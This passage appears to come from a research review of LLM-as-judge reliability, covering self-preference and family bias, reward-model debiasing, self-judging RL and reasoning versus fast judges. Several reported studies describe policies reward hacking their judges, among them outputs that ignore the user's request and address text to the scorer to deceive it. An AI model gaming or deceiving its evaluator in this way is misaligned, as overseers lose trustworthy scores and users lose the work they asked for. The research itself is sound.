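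In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that gold labels aren't enough to identify self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also judge that question poorly, and so vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion. They therefore kept the question and the opposing answer the same, and replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They measure self-preference as how much more the judge favors its own wrong answer than it favors the substitute.

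On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9% of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers, which served as the control, 4.7 percentage points more, so the 32.9% is not evidence of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1%, which was 20.0 points more than it gave those of other models, though this comparison used only 20 problems. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This excess was most consistent in the Qwen2.5 judges, especially the larger ones.

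*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After controls for quality, the ten judges showed no significant self-preference overall, although they varied considerably.

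The evidence that judges prefer their own model family seems to hold up better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from models in those families, excluding the judge's own answers. One obvious way to measure bias is to compare a judge's average score per comparison for its own family with its average for the others, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The Qwen judge gave its own family 0.620 and the others 0.460. By this measure, the Yi judge showed almost no bias, with 0.497 for its own family and 0.501 for the others.

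But Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse, so Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen answers 0.544 and Yi answers 0.421, which means each family gained 7.6 points when its own model was the judge. Across the four families, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Controlling for quality with human labels did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

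Text from their own family was also more predictable to the judges, which assigned each token a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference, because some common cause could make text both more predictable and more highly rated. To test whether it does, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

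### When an inherited preference is an error

Some inherited preferences are harmless or even correct. No fact settles whether love or freedom is the greatest thing, so the results from Christian and colleagues show that the base model influences the verdict, but not that either verdict is wrong. The influence can still matter to a developer who chose a base model for its performance and didn't intend to choose its values.

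The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested picked the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. People usually picked it too, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 13% of cases, so the bias is less serious than the 89.5% figure suggests.

Showing that a preference causes errors requires evidence about the outcome in the same cases. We have such evidence for the preference for vague answers, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of those pairs. Some of that disagreement could be noise in the human labels, but the raters agreed with one another more on vagueness than on any other feature. We also have it for the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues found after their control, at least on questions with known answers, because the judge's own answer was wrong.

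The family preference is harder to classify. If a Yi judge gives Yi answers 7.6 points more than other judges do, it may be overrating them, or the other judges may be underrating them. The choice of judge affects the result, but we can't tell from the gap which judge is more accurate.

### Removing a learned preference

The usual remedy is to add or edit preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon or extra length, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, so to fit these pairs a reward model has to score it higher even though only the rejected answer has the feature. The researchers generated 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the existing reward models further on them, in some cases mixed with ordinary examples.

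Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often models and people picked the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results varied a lot by feature, as the changes in percentage points show:

| Feature | Picks of the altered version | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
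|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For lists and flattery, disagreement may have increased slightly. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training against these features probably overcorrected. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the rejected answers, so they can teach a model either to ignore the feature or to penalise it.

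This method also requires someone to know which feature to add. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for candidates. A separate model generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, and the developers keep those that seem unrelated to quality. They then add each suspect feature to rejected answers and train the reward model on the new pairs.

Another approach keeps the original pairs and changes how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model trained on Skywork pairs. They sampled many slight variations of its parameters and recorded how the error on each training pair varied with the error on a benchmark. If the two errors rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should reduce the benchmark error. They used these estimates to calculate a new weight for every pair,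 then trained again from the start.

The benchmark, RM-Bench, has easy pairs, in which the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is. Reweighting raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 42.4% to 56.6% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 87.6% to 73.6%. A judge that relies on style gets the easy pairs right and the hard pairs wrong, so the gap between the two accuracies is a rough estimate of the share of verdicts based on style. This estimate fell from about 45% to 17%.

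The experiment kept the base model and the collection of pairs the same, so it is better evidence than a correlation that the mix of preference data helps cause the style bias. However, reweighting barely changed average accuracy on RM-Bench and lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark by 1.4 points. It also caused accuracy to collapse on prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of that collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the link with an ablation, a rerun without the suspected cause.

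Removing one bias can also make another worse once a policy trains on the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred in runs without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or overcorrecting.

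## Judging whether an answer is correct or only plausible

A judge with no preference for long or flattering answers can still accept a wrong answer because it looks right. That may be why Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution to the pictures problem, where the only error was in the last sum, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

A model of that size would almost certainly add 5, 8 and 28 correctly if asked. But it was asked whether the final answer was correct, and a judge can reply to that without adding anything. An answer is plausible if it has the features that correct answers usually have, such as clear steps and a definite total. Scoring plausibility works well as long as few wrong answers have those features, but training a policy on the scores can make such wrong answers more common.

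### Training a model on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou used Qwen3-4B as both the policy and the judge. The model wrote four answers to each arithmetic question from GSM8K, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. The required output listed the score before the explanation, so the judge presumably gave its verdict before writing out any reasoning. Zhou then paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Training ran for two rounds of 128 questions each. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, but neither the judge nor the training procedure received its results.

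On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In one of these runs, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, almost the rate for correct ones.

The new wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong. As a control, Zhou kept the same training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the known result. The difference between pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO alone, caused the inflation.

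Zhou had other judges score the same answers to test whether the model had only learned the quirks of one judge. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. The last row is for a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which accepts an answer only if all three do.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
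| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Across the three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

The judges share a blind spot, as Zhou argues, but it explains only part of the panel's 55% acceptance rate for wrong answers. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers that, even if their mistakes had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%. The stronger evidence for a common weakness is that the rates rose in every row of the table although only Qwen3-4B supplied the reward. Using the panel as the reward was worse. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

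The effect doesn't appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs, by 16 to 21 percentage points, and stayed about level in the other two. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the five.

### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts most correct answers and some wrong ones:

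pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.507. If training raises f towards 1 without changing a, the gap approaches 0.791.

Zhou describes the bound as falsifiable, but it follows from arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 1. The experiments can only show how close training comes to it:

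| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The main result, a jump from 0.72 to 0.94, comes from the top row, where Zhou switched off the model's reasoning and had it return only a final answer and a short trace. This was done to lower accuracy without changing the task. With reasoning on, the same model got 84% right on a variant of the test, and the gap was small. Quotations of the jump should therefore mention that reasoning was off.

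The judge was still poor in the third row, where it accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept. A policy can also have low accuracy without any handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. Zhou then had it judge its own programs and kept the one it rated highest out of 16. Without any training, this selection increased the gap from 0.20 for a single program to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests went from 27% to 29%.

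A judge's verdict can depend only loosely on whether a program is correct. In the same pool of programs, a Llama judge selecting the best of 16 under a strict prompt passed fewer programs than the tests did, with a gap of −0.106. Given identical programs and a lenient prompt, it passed more than the tests did, with a gap of +0.722.

### Making the judge commit to an answer

Zhou traces the failure to anchoring, in which seeing a proposed answer pulls the judge towards it. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when unsure hardly helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. This fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two, and accept the proposed answer only if they matched. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well on the full test set,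 where the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

The reason is simple. A judge that works out its own answer independently accepts a wrong one only when it makes the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy as a solver

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems in this role, so its error rate should have been at most 7%. When the judge was instructed to recompute the answer, its error rate was ten times that. Either it didn't solve the problems or the proposed answer influenced its solutions.

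The remedy also resisted exploitation when used as a reward. Over three runs, the judge that solved the problems without seeing the proposed answers accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so it learned little arithmetic from this reward in two rounds.

A judge that solves the problem itself no longer gives a fast verdict. In the runs with a Gemma policy, the solving judge had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the judge that saw the answer. Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason at all. Qwen3-4B got 21% right with its reasoning suppressed and 93% as a solving judge.

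The judge also has to be able to solve the task. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Exact matching needs a definite final answer, which an essay doesn't have. A developer with a judge that solves 93% of the problems could also train the policy directly on that judge's answers.

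### When checking is easier than solving

The usual defence of automated judges is that checking an answer takes less skill than finding one. This is clearly true for some tasks. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives several examples. Finding an antiderivative can be hard, but a program can test a proposed one by evaluating it at a few points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 7 and 25 to reach 46. Finding 25 + 3 × 7 takes some searching, but checking it takes only one multiplication and one addition.

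All of these tasks have a short, fixed procedure for checking whether an answer is right, which arithmetic word problems mostly lack. In the pictures problem only the last sum was wrong, but a judge that doesn't know this has to check every sum and confirm that they are the right sums for the question, which is nearly as much work as solving the problem.

Running a program against its tests is an easy way to verify it, but a judge that only reads the program doesn't run the tests. In Zhou's experiment, before any training or selection, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs. Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0% of those same programs and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%, while 16.4% were accepted by all three models. These verdicts got little benefit from the task being easy to verify.

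Countdown suits a judge better because the check is short enough for a language model to do itself. He et al. trained small Qwen3 models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's own verdict as the reward and a prompt that listed what to check. True accuracy kept rising. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, when the policy began to exploit them, and then recovered. Their agreement with the truth settled somewhat above 0.5, which is modest. The result therefore shows that a mediocre judge can sometimes support learning, but it doesn't show that checking had become reliable. The prompt's wording mattered for the base model, which learned with only one of the two versions tested. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either.

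A reference answer can make a hard check easy. Given that the correct total is 41, the judge or a program only has to compare 31 with 41. In Zhou's control, rewarding a match with the known answer kept the pass rate accurate. In a similar control by Wang, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points on new problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), while no combination of policy and judge gained more than 4 points on average over its runs. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain with the known answer either. Both controls replaced the judge with a program, so they show the value of a correct answer in training but not how well a judge would use one.

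### Confidence as a reward

A model can also judge its own work. The simplest way is to show it its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied this measure, which they called P(True), in 2022. These verdicts are much more informative for some models than for others. In Zhou's tests before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong arithmetic answers, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted 13% of its own.

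Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dropped the question altogether. Their method, Intuitor, uses the model's confidence while writing an answer as the only reward. They measure it by self-certainty, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

self-certainty at one token = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · pⱼ)

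and then average over the answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is right. The method relies on the observation that models tend to be more confident when they are correct.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 7,500 maths problems and compared three rewards. The "vote" reward treats the most common answer in each group as correct.

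| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Confidence did nearly as well as the known answers in mathematics and better in programming, which none of the training problems covered.

The self-certainty reward worked only while the scorer was updated with the policy. When Zhao and colleagues kept the original model as a fixed scorer, the policy learned around step 100 to append a second problem it had already solved to its answer. This raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. With an up-to-date scorer, they saw no such exploitation, and correct answers still received higher self-certainty than wrong ones.

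Later work found that the problem may only take longer to appear. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that Intuitor's accuracy on its training problems rose at first and later fell substantially as the model's output became less varied. A study by He and colleagues tested five such rewards, including self-certainty and voting, and tuned the settings of each. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every added token lowers that probability. The two rewards based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The model declined more slowly with self-certainty and voting. Even the most stable settings they found broke down after about 1,000 steps.

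### New correctness or old favourites

The early gains still need explaining. How can a model get better at mathematics without ever learning which answers are right?

Some of the apparent improvement from training a model on its own confidence comes from better formatting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and tested it on 500 problems. After 20 steps, correct answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, while correct answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289. The model had learned to put its answers where the scoring program looked for them. By step 40, the total across all formats had dropped to 261. (The text of the paper gives 235, but its breakdown by format adds up to 261.) Instruction-tuned models, which already follow formats well, gained little. A model specialised in mathematics kept improving, which Zhang and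 colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subject.

In an extreme example from Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training and 71.1% afterwards. The first score was so low because the model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It's hard to believe that it learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so most of the ability must have been there already.

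The other part is concentration. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 40% of the time and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. The formula for the best solution under a penalty, which Christian and colleagues used to define implicit rewards, multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by a constant. If p is its present probability and k the constant, the new probability is

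p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 3, the 40% rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time. Training then raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers accuracy to zero where it is wrong.

They also saw this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on each of 25 maths problems separately, for 100 passes, with a reward for confident text. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct. Two preferred answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

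Wang's runs show the same pattern with a separate judge. After 50 steps against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers were 23 percentage points more accurate on new problems. Its greedy answers, produced by always taking the most probable token, had gained only 3.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Most of the rise came from the policy more often sampling the answer it already favoured. The runs with known answers looked much the same at that stage, so this early concentration isn't specific to bad rewards. A clear gain in greedy accuracy had appeared by step 150.

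Some evidence suggests that training does more than concentrate a model on the answers it already gives most often. If that were its only effect, the trained model's accuracy could not exceed that of a majority vote among many answers from the original model. He et al. tested this on 30 competition problems with the vote reward. For a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, single answers after training were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.1% and 50.8%.

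So the model's most frequent answers must have changed on some problems, although the proof assumes they don't. One likely reason is that training on one problem alters the answers to others. In a separate test, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems where its most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Still, the gains over the majority vote were three to six problems out of 30, and the model had trained on those same problems without their answers. Training with the same reward on 512 or more problems ended in collapse.

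## Whether reasoning before the verdict makes it more reliable

Zhou's arithmetic judge became far stricter once it had to solve each problem before giving its verdict. This result may not extend to judging essays or advice, where reasoning produces an opinion rather than an exact number to match.

### Reasoning narrows the scores

Wang and colleagues tested four judges, GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without a brief explanation before the score. A judge was right if it gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, and a tie earned half a point. When the expected score was used, the judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

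How much the explanation lowered accuracy depended on how the researchers read the score. For judges scoring one answer at a time on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points with the expected score but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, rising 0.6 points with the expected score and falling 1.1 points with the most likely score.

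A made-up example shows why. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5, A is slightly better than B, and the judge gives these probabilities without any explanation:

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected score | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, but the expected score picks A. Now let the judge write an explanation first. It might write that A is solid, which fits a 4, or that A is excellent, which fits a 5. Once it has written either, nearly all the probability moves to the matching score. If writing the explanation teaches the judge nothing new, the probabilities in the table become the chances of writing each kind of explanation:

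p(score) = Σ p(explanation) · p(score | explanation)

A single explanation gives only one term of this sum. If the judge writes the most likely explanation for each answer, both answers get a 4 and tie. If it samples one explanation per answer, A wins 45% of the time, B wins 13%, and they tie 42%. Averaging the scores from many sampled explanations would recover the 4.2 and 3.8 but take many times as much compute.

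Reasoning before the verdict helps when what it finds improves the verdict more than the information it discards would have. For example, if the judge finds a wrong sum in B while writing its explanation, B's score may drop from 4 to 1, and the lost detail in the score probabilities no longer matters.

The smaller models in the study did need to write an explanation first when choosing directly between two answers. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, worse than guessing, on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. But the same model reached 81.6% without an explanation when it scored each answer separately, so switching to separate scores helped more than reasoning did.

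It is harder to see why Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with an explanation (70.2%) than without one (81.9%) on RewardBench's maths and code problems, where checking should help. A brief explanation probably isn't much of a check, since a judge can write two sentences about a solution and settle on a score without working through a single step. All four models also date from 2024, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length.

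### Where the steps need checking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with its reasoning mode on and off, so the two judges in every comparison had the same weights. The models judged three collections of answer pairs from several subjects. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger models gained less from reasoning because their fast verdicts were already better.

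Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or reconcile several criteria. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, as in many questions of fact, and harmful when it led the judge to consider things that didn't matter. For example, suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and one answer is "Canberra" while the other is "Sydney" with a paragraph of history. A fast judge will probably pick Canberra, but one that starts weighing detail and tone could end up choosing Sydney.

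A case analysis can't show how common each pattern is, but another result from the same paper suggests that the harm from reasoning is more than occasional. A small program that chose which pairs to reason about matched, and often beat, the accuracy of reasoning about every pair, with roughly half the compute. It could beat that accuracy only if the fast verdict was right on some pairs where the reasoned one was wrong. With the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.7% when the average budget went from two to three times the tokens of fast judging, but didn't improve further at four times.

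That model used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens when it reasoned about every pair as when it judged fast, depending on the collection. The difference in time can be larger. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) timed their own 8-billion-parameter judge on 1,000 cases with one graphics card. It took 16 minutes 52 seconds with written reasoning and 1 minute 19 seconds when it gave only the verdict. They describe the accuracy lost by leaving out the reasoning as marginal.

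The benefit Zhang and colleagues found may be somewhat smaller for a developer who can read a judge's probabilities. They compared the judges' stated choices, which leave out any slight preference in a fast judge's probabilities.

### Training policies on fast and reasoned verdicts

In a fixed test, the judge's behavior doesn't affect the answers it scores. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on the judge's verdicts. They trained all the judges they compared on scores from a single gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of these scored answers were used to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

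The fast judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges learned in two stages. The first was distillation, in which the judge learns to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. The second was GRPO, with a reward for coming close to the gold score:

reward = (81 − (predicted score − gold score)²) / 81

A judge that predicts 5 when the gold score is 7 receives a reward of 77/81, or 0.95, and an invalid output receives −1. In practice, this stage mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly. The share of malformed outputs, such as those that never stopped, fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

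Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge matched the gold judge with Krippendorff's alpha, on 738 examples:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For scores, disagreement is the squared difference between them. The reported alpha values are multiplied by 100, so 89 means that the squared differences were on average 11% of what chance would produce. It doesn't mean that the two judges gave the same score 89% of the time.

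Fine-tuning affected this figure far more than reasoning did. As a fast judge, the 14B model scored 41.73 before fine-tuning and 87.82 after. Before fine-tuning, reasoning gave a clear advantage at every size except 1.7B, where the model often skipped its reasoning. After fine-tuning, the gap between fast and reasoning judges was much smaller. Someone with only these results might reasonably choose a fast judge to save computing time.

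Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

All the policies trained on fast verdicts ended up reward hacking. Most of them eventually got the full 9 points from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose for a while and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, although a larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. With the Llama policy and the 14B judge, Liu and colleagues also tried the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. None of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the fall.

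Policies trained with distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept scoring higher with the gold judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Even a 14B judge without reasoning could not produce this sustained improvement. The advantage was smaller at 1.7B, where policies trained with the reasoning judge also eventually got worse, but less severely than those trained with the non-reasoning judge.

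### What the high scores were for

A sudden jump late in training is suspicious, so Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The outputs all used the same strategy to deceive the judge. They didn't do what the user had asked, and they contained text aimed at whoever was scoring them. The gold judge rated them highly, so its scores didn't show that these policies had also hacked their reward in the sense that matters to a user.

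The gold judge's prompt already instructed it to look for text written to win a high score and to treat any such answer as very poor. Liu and colleagues had added that rule because they had seen similar outputs in a preliminary study. They then rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing requests, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored 39.1% on the harder requests, which include software and maths problems.

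A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, did better still. This 8B judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and its fast counterpart on 90.0%. Training with the fast judge again led to reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. It isn't credible that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had become as good as o3 at software engineering. The Qwen policies trained with the single-answer judges scored lower than the Llama policy on the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models.

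### Judges that agree equally well

The most informative part of the study is a set of variations on the judges. In one, Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for each request and showed it to a fast 14B judge, both during its training and while it scored the policy. They wanted to give the fast judge some of the benefit of the gold judge's thinking without making it reason. In another, they skipped the distillation and trained reasoning judges only by rewarding them for matching the gold score.

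| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 14B | 87.82 | Low by the end |
| Fast, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low by the end |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.34 | High by the end |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.94 | High by the end |
| Reasoning, 8B, not distilled | 85.99 | Low by the end |
| Reasoning, 4B, not distilled | 85.10 | Low by the end |

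The rubrics made the fast judge more accurate. Before fine-tuning, they raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.73 to 60.90, and after fine-tuning, the fast judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table. The policies trained with it still ended in reward hacking. The distilled 8B judge agreed slightly less with the gold judge, but the policies trained with it kept their high gold scores.

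That pair of judges differs in size as well as in reasoning. The two reasoning judges with agreement of 85.94 and 85.99 make a cleaner comparison. The smaller one, the 4B judge, did better, and only it had learned its reasoning from the gold judge. Reasoning alone was not enough, since a Qwen3-4B model used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning gave very limited improvement.

Liu and colleagues suggest that distillation matters so much because learning from the reasoning process gives a judge finer-grained supervision than learning from final scores. This is plausible, since a score of 3 marks an answer as bad without identifying the fault. Reasoning that identifies the fault could help the judge recognise it in an answer unlike any it has seen.

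But a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its errors. A policy trained against the copy will then find outputs that both judges overrate, so its gold scores stay high. A policy trained against a fast judge is more likely to exploit errors that the gold judge doesn't share, and the gold judge gives those outputs low scores. If this explanation is right, all the policies exploited their judges, but the gold scores only revealed it for those trained against fast judges.

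The deceptive outputs fit this second explanation well, at least for the rapid rise late in training. The slow rise before it could have been real improvement, but only an outside measure, such as people rating the answers, could show how much of it was. GPT-4.1 had the same blind spots, so they aren't peculiar to gpt-oss-120b.

### How much reasoning

Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning. They distilled a separate 8B judge from the gold model's reasoning at low, medium and high effort.

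| Effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

(The paper gives 85.99 both for the medium-effort judge and for the 8B judge without distillation. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores from that judge sooner and hacked it more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5. Going from medium to high effort took about five times as many tokens and raised agreement by only 3.35 points, but the high-effort judge produced better policies on average.

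These judges differed in their training data as well as in the length of their reasoning. Liu and colleagues kept only the training cases in which the gold judge's verdict at low or medium effort matched its verdict at high effort. That left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and 165,000 for the medium-effort one. The removed cases were probably the harder ones, which needed more reasoning. Still, the low-effort judge's 43 tokens of reasoning are only a sentence or two, and it was the least accurate of the fine-tuned judges described here. Reasoning this brief may lose the advantages of a fast verdict without adding much of a check.

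### A study with the opposite result

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov made a similar comparison in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), and the fast judges usually beat the reasoning judges. For their gold judge, they fine-tuned a Qwen3-32B model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes. It got 79% of new pairs right. They then used its verdicts on further pairs to train fast and reasoning judges from 0.6B to 14B parameters.

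On the fixed test, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, much as in the other studies. The policies were trained by online DPO, a version of Zhou's training method in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to choose between. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs on which the judge's two verdicts cancelled out.

Raychev and colleagues rated the policies with Elo, the chess rating system, and the gold judge decided each match. The table shows how far the best policy from a fast judge was ahead of the best one from a reasoning judge of the same size.

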